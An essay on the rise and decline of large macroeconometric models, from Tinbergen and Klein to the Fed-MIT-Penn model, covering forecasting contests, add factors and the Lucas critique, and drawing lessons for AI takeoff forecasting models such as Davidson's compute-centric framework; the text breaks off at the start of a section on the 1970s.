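# What the decline of large macroeconomic models suggests for AI takeoff models

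## What large economic models and AI takeoff models contain

A macroeconometric model is a system of equations for a whole economy, with coefficients estimated from past data. Between the 1940s and the 1970s, economists built larger and larger ones, the biggest with hundreds of equations, to forecast output and unemployment and to estimate the effects of tax cuts and spending programmes. Academic economists then mostly dropped them. The usual explanation is that the models forecast the 1970s badly and that the economist Robert Lucas argued their coefficients would change when policy changed. *The History of Macroeconometric Modeling* (Boumans and Duarte, 2019) repeats this account and partly disputes it. Central banks and governments never stopped using such models, but many observers learned this only in 2014, when the US Federal Reserve published its own model's equations.

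A takeoff model is a set of equations that forecasts the timing or speed of AI takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating cognitive work to surpassing humans at nearly all of it. Researchers have built several of these models since 2020. Much of their mathematics comes from growth economics, and like the large macroeconomic models, they link many uncertain relationships to produce one forecast. The record of those earlier models is therefore worth studying, but how much of it applies to takeoff models depends on what each kind of model contains.

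### How a macroeconometric model works

Carl Christ, an American econometrician, gave a miniature model of the US economy in an encyclopedia entry of the 1960s, *Econometric Models, Aggregate*. With a simple tax rule it comes down to two equations, in billions of 1954 dollars a year:

consumption = 5.7 + 0.69 × disposable income + 0.25 × last year's consumption

income = consumption + investment + government purchases

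The top line is a behavioural equation that describes how households spend. Its three numbers come from 27 years of US data, covering 1929–41 and 1946–59. A household with an extra dollar after tax spends about 69 cents of it within the year, and the 0.25 represents the influence of past habits. The equation holds only approximately, but its typical error of 2.7 billion dollars is small compared with consumption of about 104 to 289 billion. The bottom line is an accounting identity, in which Christ includes net exports in government purchases. It is true by definition, so nothing in it needs to be estimated.

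The user has to supply the model with investment, government purchases and the tax rate, which economists call exogenous variables. The model's equations then determine income and consumption, the endogenous variables.

Suppose that taxes take a quarter of all income, that last year's consumption was 280, and that investment and government purchases together come to 120. Putting the consumption equation into the identity gives

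income = (5.7 + 0.25 × 280 + 120) ÷ (1 − 0.69 × 0.75) ≈ 406

and consumption of about 286. If the government buys 10 more, income goes up by about 21, because each dollar of spending becomes somebody's income and that person spends part of it in turn.

The solved version is the model's reduced form. In this example, it is a rule that an extra dollar of investment or government purchases goes with about 2.07 extra dollars of income. A forecaster could fit that rule to historical data without using the theory, and forecast well with it for years. But if the government cuts the tax rate from 25 to 20 per cent, the 2.07 becomes 2.23 and income is about 437. A forecaster using the old rule would still expect 406. The consumption equation still holds, because households have not changed their habits. This is why economists distinguish a structural equation, which describes how some group behaves,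 from a reduced form, which describes a statistical relationship between observed quantities without specifying the behaviour that produces it.

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo imagined a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tester could find a very accurate relationship between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. That might be all a driver needs, but the relationship would break down as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the degree that it survives changes elsewhere in the system, as the laws of friction do. He also gave a warning that is relevant to modellers in any field. When the data cover a period of little change, economic relationships often look simpler than theory suggests, so researchers drop the variables that seem to have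 no effect. Those variables may be the ones that would have explained why a relationship later broke down. No statistical procedure finds the autonomous relationships. Haavelmo thought that finding them took factual knowledge and intuition, and called it "an art".

Even the consumption equation may fail his test. As the 1989 announcement of Haavelmo's Nobel Prize explained, an economist who wants to work out how a change in fiscal policy will affect household spending needs a propensity to consume that earlier fiscal policy has not shaped. But the 0.69 comes from particular decades, with their own taxes and expectations about those taxes. The Lucas critique is that relationships estimated under one policy regime (the rule by which a government or central bank acts) can change when the regime does, because people adjust their expectations.

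### From Tinbergen to the Brookings model

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built the first such model in 1936, with 24 equations, to find out whether the Netherlands could recover from the Depression without more exports. Hall, Jacobs and Pagan suspect that he needed that many equations because of the list of policies he had to compare, which included public investment and a devaluation of the guilder (*Macro-Econometric System Modelling @75*, 2013). His 1939 model of the US had 48 equations. In 1944 the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago, hired Lawrence Klein to build a better one with Haavelmo's statistical methods, and a 16-equation version was running within about a year (Bjerkholt, *Lawrence R. Klein 1920–2013*, 2014). Klein and Arthur Goldberger built another model in 1955, with 20 or 25 equations depending on the version.

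The Brookings model, a joint project of many economists, reached 219 equations in 1965. By 1969 it had 230 equations, of which 118 were approximate relationships rather than identities, and 104 exogenous variables or parameters. Fromm, Klein and Schink (1972), in *Short- and Long-Term Simulations with the Brookings Model*, report that the model treated car inventories, two-family houses and dock strikes separately, and that many coefficients had shifted significantly between 1948–53 and 1954–60. They therefore dropped the early years and re-estimated the model on 1954–65, which left 48 quarters of data.

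### The same parts in a takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, presents one of the most influential takeoff models. The model estimates how long AI will take to go from readily automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to readily automating all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

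The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used, multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth of the computation that those of 2020 needed for the same result, each operation in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run (the computation that goes into producing a single AI system), Davidson writes

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

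This is an identity, like the national accounts, and because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Spending on chips, spending on chip design and the number of software researchers drive the three terms. Davidson sets the early growth of these inputs outside the model. He supposes, for instance, that once AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending on hardware research starts to grow by about 17 per cent a year. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, labour and general productivity are also set outside the model, while the equations determine capital, compute and automation at each time step.

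The next component is a rule that converts effective compute into automated tasks. In Davidson's central case, a training run equivalent to 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms yields AI that can perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36, or 10,000 times as many, yields AI that can perform all of them. The rule has the same role as the consumption function in Christ's model, and if it is badly wrong, nearly all the later calculations will be too.

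Finally, the model includes feedback from automation to AI research. When AI takes over a fraction x of tasks, people can concentrate on the remainder, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Running many AI systems on the automated tasks raises output further, until the tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck. The size of this further gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³, so automating half of all tasks would make output between 2 and 8 times as high. The same arithmetic applies to AI research, although the computation available for experiments also limits software research. Faster research raises effective compute, which allows more tasks to be automated, which speeds up research again.

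In a simple version of Davidson's model, rising human investment alone adds about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year and crosses the gap in 8 years. Accounting more carefully for delays and bottlenecks lengthens that to about 12 years, and adding the feedback from automation shortens it to about 5. When Davidson draws the uncertain parameters at random from ranges he finds plausible, the median is about 3 years.

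Takeoff models are small compared with the large economic models of 1969. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, a detailed recent takeoff model, and proposes an alternative with 8 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The smaller model gives a median date of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99 per cent of AI research and development. The source of takeoff models' numbers is a bigger worry than their size, because they do not have hundreds of equations that nobody can keep track of.

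### Estimated, borrowed and guessed

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces the model's design to an earlier AI forecast by Ajeya Cotra and to economic models of automation such as the one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The research group Epoch AI built a larger model, *GATE* (2025), along similar lines. In the appendix, the group is unusually frank about where each value comes from. Together, the two models combine three kinds of ingredient.

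| Part of the model | Value or form | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to hardware research | Each doubling of cumulative spending brings about 5 doublings of computation per dollar | Estimated: Davidson fits a growth model to past data |
| Wear on AI chips | 30 per cent a year | Estimated: *GATE* uses failures among 18,688 processors in one supercomputer |
| Link from research spending to efficiency | An equation in which progress can get harder as technology improves | Borrowed: *GATE* adapts a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones |
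| Effect of automation on output | Tasks that replace one another imperfectly | Borrowed: Davidson adapts the economics of automation |
| Effective compute for all cognitive tasks | 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms | Guessed, with some evidence: Davidson |
| Rise in GDP from unlimited AI labour without new machines or buildings | About sixfold | Guessed: Davidson calls it a "wild guess" |

Some parameters fall between estimates and assumptions. GATE needs a number for how much progress extra research effort produces, and by far the best data came from Stockfish, a chess program. GATE anchors "weakly" on the Stockfish estimate of 0.4, multiplies it by 0.35 to convert from researchers to dollars, and uses the resulting 0.14 for both software in general and chip design. That value is based on data, but only loosely. For the highest efficiency that algorithms could ever reach, Epoch offers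 three rough arguments, which point to further gains of ten, twelve and four orders of magnitude. It calls the parameter "highly speculative" and allows anything from a 50-fold to a 100-million-fold improvement.

Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude has a similar basis. GPT-3, an early language model, took about 300 times as much computation as its predecessor, GPT-2. He guesses that two more increases of that size might close the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ in humans suggest about two ("extrapolating heroically", in his words). He settles on four and treats anything from one to eight as plausible. At half an order of magnitude a year, closing the gap would take between 2 and 16 years, before counting any feedback from automation.

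Christ's 0.69 could also be wrong, but the next year's national accounts would start to show it. Davidson estimated that, when he wrote, AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks, so no one had observed any of the range from 20 to 100 per cent. To methodologists of the older school, this seems a more severe form of a familiar problem, which is that an equation can describe behaviour in principle and still have very little data behind it.

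### Forecasting, judging a policy and organising thought

People have used both kinds of model for three purposes, and a model can be bad for one and good for another.

For forecasting, a relationship only has to persist. The gas-pedal rule, for example, works while the road stays flat. From 1952 on, economists used the Klein–Goldberger model and its successors every November to predict the next year's US output. By Christ's tally, the forecasts for 1953 to 1962 were within 1 per cent in seven years out of ten, but 6.4 per cent too low for 1955 and 4 per cent too low for 1959. Macroeconomic forecasters also use judgement, in the form of add factors, which are numbers they add to an equation's output to bring a forecast into line with what they believe. Davidson does something similar when he adjusts his simulated results by eye for delays and sudden jumps that the equations leave out. The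 adjustment hardly changes his median, but it raises the 90th percentile for the length of takeoff from 12.5 years to 20.

Judging a policy requires more, because the policy itself may change the relationships in the model. Christ gives the example of a conditional forecast that national income will rise 7 per cent if the government cuts taxes and 4 per cent if it does not. The comparison is useful only if the model's equations still hold after the cut. Epoch presents GATE partly as a tool for comparing how taxes, subsidies or labour-market rules would affect the path of automation.

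A model can also help people think. Bjerkholt writes that the Cowles Commission wanted Klein's model mainly for understanding economic fluctuations, and that few people at the time had considered using a model to guide policy. Davidson put his model online so that readers could enter their own values. The fall from 12 years to 5 when automation feeds back into research is informative even to someone who rejects both numbers, because it shows which assumption to argue about. The risk of using a model this way is that the equations omit something that turns out to matter, and people argue only about what the equations include.

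Large macroeconomic models failed in several distinct ways. Simple forecasts were often as accurate as theirs, coefficients drifted, and people changed their behaviour when policy changed. In some cases economists could not tell from the data which of several sets of equations was right. Which of these failures could recur in AI takeoff models, and for which of the three jobs would it matter?

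## The Federal Reserve's model of the 1960s and its contests with simple forecasts

Poor forecasting is the easiest of these failures to check, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. The Fed-MIT-Penn model is a good case. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Pennsylvania built it between 1966 and 1970, and the Fed used it for about 25 years. In its early years, economists tested it and its rivals against forecasts that used no economic theory. The simple forecasts often won, though what this proved is less obvious than it looks.

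### One model, two purposes

In the early 1960s, critics of every school accused the Fed of not knowing how its actions affected the economy. James Tobin, a Keynesian (roughly, an economist who thinks that spending decisions drive output), wrote that the Fed relied on "a general faith that virtue pays". Monetarists, who gave the leading role to the quantity of money, disagreed with Tobin about most things but made the same criticism. According to *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modeling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019), the Fed's research staff responded by seeking a model that would produce forecasts for the committee that sets monetary policy and trace how a change in, say, bank reserves would affect spending by households and firms.

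In 1963 Milton Friedman and David Meiselman published evidence that the link between money and output was closer and steadier than the Keynesian link between spending and output. Albert Ando of Pennsylvania and Franco Modigliani of MIT replied that Friedman and Meiselman had chosen the wrong variables. The dispute filled a hundred pages of one issue of the *American Economic Review* in 1965 without being resolved. Both sides were fitting two-variable reduced forms, and even tests on new data could not show which was best. Modigliani and Ando concluded that they needed a large structural model to settle the argument. Around 1966 they teamed up with Frank de Leeuw and Edward Gramlich, who led the work at the Fed.

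The first version had about 65 to 70 behavioural equations, far fewer than the Brookings model, but it covered money in more detail. Monetary policy affected the rest of the economy through three main channels. Higher interest rates raised the cost of capital, which discouraged people and firms from buying houses, machinery and durable goods. They also lowered share prices, which reduced households' wealth and therefore their spending. The third channel was credit rationing, in which lenders turn borrowers away instead of charging them more, and it mattered most for mortgages.

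Graduate students wrote many of the blocks of equations, often working alone for months with their own data. Each block might fit its own data well, but nobody knew whether the blocks would work together. The team tested this with dynamic simulations, which used the model's results for one quarter as inputs for the next, for up to 38 quarters. The results often exploded. The team considered it a major achievement when a simulation stayed fairly close to the actual data for 32 quarters. In December 1967 Ando reported to Modigliani that the rent equation was so poor that they had left it out, that the price equation was unsatisfactory, and that the colleague assigned to the consumption sector had done no work on it.

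The two purposes soon conflicted. In March 1968 de Leeuw found that simulation errors fell if the consumption equations gave less weight to current income and more to past income. Modigliani objected that current income was included on theoretical grounds, because people put part of a temporary windfall into durable goods. Changing the weights to improve the fit also altered the model's answer to a question Congress might ask. De Leeuw noted that the effects of policy would now build up more gradually, and that government spending would have a larger effect than a tax cut of the same size.

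Fed staff began using the model in 1970, according to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*. They blended its output with the views of colleagues who followed particular industries. Its influence on policy is unclear. Arthur Burns, who became chairman that year, distrusted such models, and several officials recalled that he had the staff write the middle of three policy scenarios around the policy he already preferred. Among the model's builders, Ando was not optimistic about its short-run forecasts, and Gramlich admitted in 1969 that its forecasting "left something to be desired".

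### Add factors

In practice, forecasters always corrected the equations with judgemental add factors before issuing a forecast. Kling (2011), who worked with these models at the Congressional Budget Office and the Fed, explains the practice in *Macroeconometrics*. His example is an equation whose value for consumer spending is 2 per cent too low.

Suppose the statisticians report spending of 1,000 for the latest quarter, while the equation gives 980 for that quarter and 990 for the next. Without a correction, the forecast is that spending will fall from 1,000 to 990, although the equation's own figures rise by 10. So the forecaster has to decide why the equation missed. If the cause was a one-off, such as a rush to buy before a strike, no correction is needed. If the gap looks likely to last, the forecaster adds 20, which makes the forecast 1,010. If it looks likely to fade, the forecaster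 might add 15 for the next quarter, then 10, then 5.

The forecaster then has to solve the whole model again. In Christ's two-equation model, adding 20 to the consumption equation raises income by about 41. That may push another variable to a value the forecaster finds implausible, which calls for another add factor. A large commercial model could contain hundreds of add factors.

Kling points out that an add factor is a roundabout way of using last quarter's value, which is usually the best single predictor of this quarter's. Modellers could have put that value directly into the equation, but it then tends to account for most of the forecast, leaving little role for taxes or interest rates. An add factor let them keep the equation they believed in and still start the forecast close to last quarter's value.

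Critics called the forecasters' corrections fudging. After the oil crisis of 1973, the models kept predicting too little inflation, and forecasters needed the corrections more. Robert Lucas argued that equations which needed constant correction must be misconceived, and that the forecasters' success was no evidence for their models. The monetarist Karl Brunner had made a related point in 1973. He distinguished the "pragmatic" claim that a model forecasts well from the "cognitive" claim that its theory is true, and said that so much adjustment went into the forecasts that their success could not support the theory.

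The modellers had a good answer to criticism of their accuracy. Backhouse and Cherrier cite a survey by the Yale economist Ray Fair of results for the Wharton School's model and one from the Office of Business Economics (OBE) in the US Department of Commerce. When forecasters issued real forecasts, they had to guess the future values of exogenous variables such as government spending. Researchers later ran the equations with the true values but without the forecasters' adjustments, and the errors were larger than in the real forecasts. The forecasters' judgement therefore improved accuracy more than knowing the true values did, which is a strong defence of the forecasters but counts against the equations.

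Kling writes that subscribers to the commercial models were in effect paying for the hunches of the people who ran them. He recalls studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in which the forecasts were not very accurate with add factors and "hopelessly off base without them". Businesses did not mind, because they wanted a forecast that took account of last month's news and was consistent across hundreds of variables, and a model with an experienced operator gave them one.

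### The contests

Comparing a model with a naive benchmark removes the operator's judgment from the comparison. If a forecast that uses no economics is as accurate as the one from the model's equations, the equations have not improved the forecast.

Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, ran an early contest of this kind. Andrew Marshall had found that several equations in Lawrence Klein's 16-equation model failed badly for 1946 and 1947. Christ revised the model to ten estimated equations and four identities, fitted it to the years between the wars plus 1946 and 1947, and used it to predict 1948. He compared its predictions with two simple forecasts. One set every variable equal to its 1947 value, and the other assumed that each variable would change by as much as it had the year before.

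Each benchmark came closer than the model for 7 of 13 variables. The worst miss was private output. In billions of 1934 dollars, the model predicted 72.5, the no-change forecast was 87.3, and the actual figure was 90.3. The model did better on some variables that moved a lot that year. For the private wage bill, its error was 7.1 billion, against 10.0 billion for no change. Taken one at a time, all but one of the ten estimated equations fitted 1948 about as well as Christ could have expected from their past performance. The exception was the consumption function. Yet the equations gave poor predictions when Christ solved them as a system.

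One year is very little evidence, and Klein also objected to the data. Christ's figures showed real output falling by more than 10 per cent between 1946 and 1947. Klein did not believe this, because employment had risen by 2.5 million in Christ's own series and the Fed's index of industrial production had gone from 170 to 187. He suspected that the end of wartime price controls had distorted the price indexes. Later annual models had mixed results. Christ's benchmarks beat the early versions of the Klein–Goldberger model, but Daniel Suits found that a later version beat them.

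*The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) reports a much bigger contest. Cooper re-estimated seven models, which determined between 4 and 31 variables each, on data for 1949–60. He then used them to forecast each of the 20 quarters from 1961 to 1965, one quarter ahead. For each forecast, he gave the models the true values of their exogenous variables and the true data for all earlier quarters.

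Cooper's benchmark was an autoregression, which predicts a series from a weighted sum of its own recent values. In the published discussion Michael McCarthy of the Wharton School gave an example for real gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP):

GNP = 1.443 × last quarter's GNP − 0.4413 × GNP two quarters ago + 1.68

Cooper's rule used up to eight past quarters, with the weights that fitted best. No change and steady growth are special cases of this rule, so it is harder to beat than Christ's benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for GNP, which is the square root of Cooper's published mean squared error.

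| Forecast | Real GNP, typical error ($ billion) | GNP in current prices, typical error ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Fromm | 4.6 | 11.7 |
| Autoregression | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Goldfeld | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| Liu | 12.2 | 16.1 |
| OBE | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Klein | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| Friend–Taubman | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| Wharton | 48.8 | 29.7 |

Cooper's summary covers 33 variables or groups of variables. The autoregression forecast 18 of them better than any of the economic models did. It did especially well on wages, employment, prices and interest rates. The economic models did better on inventory investment and imports. Cooper concluded that they were not, in general, better than mechanical forecasts.

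The Fed-MIT-Penn model was too new for Cooper's study. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, made a similar comparison between its forecasts and those of ARIMA equations, a family of statistical rules that extends the autoregression. Together with Cooper's results, the article helped to convince many academics that such rules could outperform large economic models. Stephen Goldfeld of Princeton, who built one of the models in Cooper's study, reported results more favourable to the Fed's model. In his one-quarter forecasts for 1958–68, a version of it had a typical error for real GNP of about 3.5 billion dollars, compared with about 4.6 billion for an autoregression over a slightly different period. But the model's builders had already seen the data for most of those quarters when they wrote the equations, so this was an easier test than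 forecasting new data.

### Did Cooper test the models that people used?

The modellers' replies to Cooper are worth taking seriously because the Wharton figure in the table is so bad. Cooper himself cites an earlier study that found Wharton's published forecasts more accurate over five years than those of several leading business economists. That record is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 48.8 billion dollars one quarter ahead, unless what Cooper ran was very different from what Wharton ran.

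McCarthy argued that a working forecaster re-estimates a model often, looks for equations that have gone wrong and allows for tax changes that Congress has already passed. Cooper used the same fixed equations from 1961 to the end of 1965, despite the tax cut of 1964. Cooper also estimated every model on data that included the Korean War, which some builders had deliberately left out, and converted a model of half-yearly changes into one of quarterly levels. Goldfeld complained that Cooper had re-estimated his spending equations in current dollars when the originals were in real terms.

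These complaints about the ranking of individual models are fair, but they are weaker as a defence of econometric modelling. If a model works only when its builder keeps repairing it, much of the forecast comes from the builder's knowledge, and Cooper had set out to measure what the equations contributed without that knowledge.

The objection about horizon is better. McCarthy doubted that many institutions plan only one quarter ahead, and autoregressions get worse quickly as the horizon lengthens. The OBE's economists published average errors for real GNP over 1955–66. One quarter ahead, their unadjusted model missed by 3.1 billion dollars and an autoregression by 3.6 billion. Four quarters ahead the errors were 5.4 and 11.4 billion, and six quarters ahead they were 6.0 and 14.4 billion. The comparison favors the model, because the OBE had fitted it to those same years. Models in such simulations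 were also usually given the true course of government spending, which over six quarters is information the autoregression lacks. Even so, such a wide gap suggests the equations contained something useful about the following year that recent values of GNP did not.

The horizon poses a different problem for testing a takeoff model. Cooper could score forecasts over 20 quarters, but a takeoff model's main result is the date of a single event that is some years away and may never happen. A fair contest would have to compare the model's interim predictions, such as spending on AI chips or growth in effective compute, with a naive forecast that extends the trend. A model could tie with the trend for years and still be right about what happens when automation starts to speed up research, because the two forecasts may be nearly the same until then.

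### Losing a contest and being wrong

Even if these contests show that the large models forecast no better than a simple rule, it does not follow that the models misdescribed the economy, though people often treat the two conclusions as one.

Suppose a consumption equation correctly describes how households respond to a tax cut. Something outside the equation, perhaps a passing mood of optimism, has pushed spending $6 billion above the equation's value, and nine-tenths of such a gap usually lasts into the next quarter. The equation's forecast for that quarter will then be about $5.4 billion too low. If spending changes by only $3 billion, a no-change forecast will be more accurate, even though it can't be used to work out the effect of a tax cut. Adding $5.4 billion to the equation's forecast, an adjustment called an add factor, would correct the forecast without changing how the equation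 describes households. Something like this happened in Cooper's contest. He made no allowance for the previous quarter's error, and by the OBE's figures, a mechanical allowance of that sort reduces its model's error one quarter ahead by about 25%.

A rule can also forecast well without explaining the mechanism behind what it forecasts. Haavelmo's rule about the gas pedal, for example, forecasts a car's speed very well but doesn't explain how the engine works.

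Christ used this distinction in 1951 to defend his model. He wrote that an economic model may be preferable even if a naive forecast does equally well, because the economic model may be able to predict the effects of different policies. Friedman, who discussed the paper, replied that a naive model can make policy predictions too, since one can assert that the policy will have no effect. He called it "a pure act of faith" to believe the economic model's estimates of policy effects, because they came from the same year-to-year changes that the model had just failed to predict.

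Friedman was right that a modeller who loses the forecasting contest needs other evidence before asking a government to rely on the model. But "no effect" is also a claim about policy, and a no-change forecast can do well for years without testing that claim if policy changes little. The contest therefore did little to support or undermine either the model's claim about policy or the claim that policy has no effect.

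Stability is a more direct test of whether a model describes behaviour, and the models did worse on it. Cooper checked whether each equation's errors in 1961–65 were larger than its fit to 1949–60 would suggest. Almost all the spending equations, except those for inventory investment, showed signs of structural change, as did most of the employment and earnings equations. The OBE's economists replied that they had never expected their equations to hold across a war. They conceded that a model valid only for the years used to estimate it would not be worth much, but hoped that the structure of the economy changed slowly enough for the equations to be useful in the short run.

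The builders of the Fed's model had already planned for drift. In an undated memorandum on maintaining the model, Ando gives three reasons why equations go wrong as new data arrive: institutions change, the definitions of the data change, or the theory was unsatisfactory to begin with. A forecaster can correct for all three with the same add factor. But someone estimating the effects of a new policy has to find out which one is responsible, because an equation based on a bad theory may still give the wrong answer after the add factor has corrected its forecasts.

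### Customers arrive and academics leave

None of this hurt sales. In 1969 the University of Pennsylvania set up a non-profit organisation, Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates, which took over maintaining the Fed-MIT-Penn model when the original project ended. Otto Eckstein of Harvard founded Data Resources, and Michael Evans, a former colleague of Klein's, founded Chase Econometrics. The three dominated the market in the 1970s. In 1979 the publisher McGraw-Hill bought Data Resources for more than $100 million.

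Academic interest was falling over the same years. The Richmond Fed describes the Fed-MIT-Penn project as the high point of joint work between academics and policymakers on such models, and attributes the decline largely to Lucas's 1976 critique. Kling agrees that the critique drove academics away, but thinks it had little to do with why the models performed badly in the 1970s. He attributes their poor performance to a lack of data, since modelers had only a few dozen informative observations for choosing among thousands of plausible equations. By his estimate, research based on the traditional models had been missing from peer-reviewed journals for thirty years.

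The Fed kept developing its model regardless. Backhouse and Cherrier report that it had 124 behavioural equations and 197 exogenous variables by 1985, and that the staff replaced it only in 1996, with FRB/US. Economists could not use small models with tidier theory to answer the range of questions that officials asked, or to produce the detailed scenarios that businesses paid for. Officials also needed numbers by a deadline. In January 2009 two economists advising President-elect Barack Obama averaged estimates from a private forecasting firm and from FRB/US. They reported that government purchases worth 1 per cent of GDP would raise GDP by 1.57 per cent, and that the planned stimulus would create 3,675,000 jobs. Kling, a long-standing sceptic, thinks the evidence could hardly rule out any value for the effect of purchases on GDP. He also admits that economists who say so "come across as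 nihilistic and unhelpful", and that they cannot compete with someone who has an estimate in the market for policy advice.

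## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Ando's memorandum gave three reasons why a model's equations go wrong. Lucas added another in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An equation can have good theory behind it and fit its data perfectly but still mispredict the effects of a new policy, because many coefficients combine fixed features of behaviour with people's expectations of what the government will do. When the policy regime changes, those expectations change, and so do the coefficients.

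Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and would get better, and he took the growing sophistication of the naive benchmarks as a compliment to the models. He objected to using the models to compare policies, and above all to the claim that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it put up with more inflation.

### A trade-off that disappears when a government relies on it

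In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study showing that between 1861 and 1957, British wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for US prices in 1960, and economists came to treat the Phillips curve as a set of combinations of inflation and unemployment from which a government could choose. Large models had included an equation relating wages to unemployment since the Klein–Goldberger model of 1955. By the early 1970s, simulations with most of the major models implied that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was permanent.

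Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that it was not, because inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise. A simple version of their view, in per cent, is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that inflation has stayed close to 2 per cent for years, so everyone expects 2. Years with inflation of 1, 2 and 3 per cent then have unemployment of 6.5, 6 and 5.5 per cent. An economist who has no data on expectations and fits a line to these years will find

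unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The fit is perfect. The 0.5 is a feature of behaviour, but the 7 is 6 plus half of the inflation that people expected. Nobody could have learned this from the data, because expected inflation never changed. This illustrates Haavelmo's warning that quiet periods make economic relationships look simpler than they are.

Now the government uses the line to choose 6 per cent inflation, which should lower unemployment to 4 per cent. In the first year it does, because inflation is 4 points higher than people expected. But as people come to expect higher inflation, unemployment rises again, to 5 per cent when they expect 4 per cent inflation and to 6 per cent when they expect 6. Unemployment is back where it started, but inflation is three times as high. If the government then brings inflation back to 2 per cent while people still expect 6, unemployment rises to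 8 per cent.

An add factor would hide the problem. A forecaster who sees unemployment of 6 per cent where the equation gave 4 will add 2 to the equation, which becomes 9 − 0.5 × inflation. The next forecast will be accurate. But the corrected equation implies that the government can lower unemployment to 5 per cent by accepting 8 per cent inflation, which is as false as the trade-off implied by the original equation.

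Modellers of the time knew that prices respond with delays, so they included past inflation in their equations. Lucas showed that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that under the old regime, 60 per cent of any departure from 2 per cent inflation usually lasted into the next year, and people knew this. Their expected inflation was then 0.8 + 0.6 × last year's inflation, and the fitted equation is

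unemployment = 6.4 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.3 × last year's inflation

For a permanent inflation rate of 6 per cent, this equation gives unemployment of 5.2 per cent, but the correct unemployment rate is still 6 per cent. The 0.3 reflects how long bursts of inflation used to last, and the new policy changes that.

In Lucas's own derivation, the slope can change as well. He imagined sellers who see the price of their own product at once but learn the general price level only later. A higher price might mean that customers want more of the product, which is a reason to produce more. Or it might just be inflation, which is not. Sellers therefore attribute to their own market a share of any unexpected price rise equal to

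variance of relative prices ÷ (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. If erratic policy then triples the variance of the general price level, the share drops to a quarter and output responds half as strongly to an inflation surprise. So a government that keeps using inflation surprises to raise output makes them less effective.

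### Spending, investment and the general argument

Lucas used the Phillips curve as one example in a wider argument. Economists usually compared policies by holding a model's coefficients fixed and feeding in different paths for taxes or the money supply. But the coefficients summarise decisions, such as how much a household saves, that people make based on what they expect. Holding the coefficients fixed assumes that those expectations stay the same when policy changes. Lucas proposed that economists instead treat the coefficients as a function of the policy rule and try to estimate that function.

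Lucas's consumption example starts from Friedman's theory that households base their spending on the income they expect to last. Suppose they spend 90 cents of each dollar of lasting income, and about 40 per cent of a typical rise in income has lasted in the past. An economist looking at the data will find that households spend about 36 cents of each extra dollar. But they will spend closer to 90 cents if the government announces a tax cut that they believe is permanent, and much less than 36 if it announces a one-year rebate. Lucas added that an explicitly temporary tax surcharge would immediately change the relationship between spending and after-tax income, so even a forecast for the next few quarters would be wrong.

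Another of Lucas's examples was an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new machinery. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits in work that Lucas considered among the best of its kind. They assumed that firms would regard any change in the credit as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to buy now rather than later, which works only if they expect the credit to end.

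A one-year credit reduces the cost of using a machine that year by much more than a permanent credit does. A machine that costs $100, loses 15 per cent of its value each year and is financed at 14 per cent a year costs the firm $29 to use for a year. A permanent 10 per cent credit lowers the price of every machine, so that cost falls by a tenth to $26.10. With a one-year credit, the firm pays $90 plus $12.60 in financing, but at the end of the year its machine is worth $85 because new ones cost $100 again. The year's use has therefore cost $17.60, a saving of $11.40, compared with $2.90 under the permanent credit.

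Lucas also allowed for firms that put off buying while they wait for the next credit. He found that if the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, its effect is about 4.5 times the standard estimate. For a credit that comes and goes constantly, the ratio is about 7. He thought realistic delays in investment would lower the 4.5 figure somewhat. The standard method underestimated the policy's effect in this example, so the critique does not imply that policy never works.

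Lucas praised the models' forecasts but dismissed their policy simulations. He based this distinction on how forecasters worked. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often and adjusted them after every run of errors, as if the coefficients drifted. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had described a model in which each coefficient takes a small random step every quarter. If the typical step is 0.01, a coefficient will be off by about 0.01 after one quarter and about 0.1 after a hundred, and the error grows without limit. A forecaster who keeps updating can therefore do well one quarter ahead with a model that is unreliable over the long run. Lucas thought that much of the drift came from people adapting to policy, which made it systematic rather than random.

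### The 1970s, and whether to repair or start again

US consumer prices and unemployment moved as follows, in annual averages.

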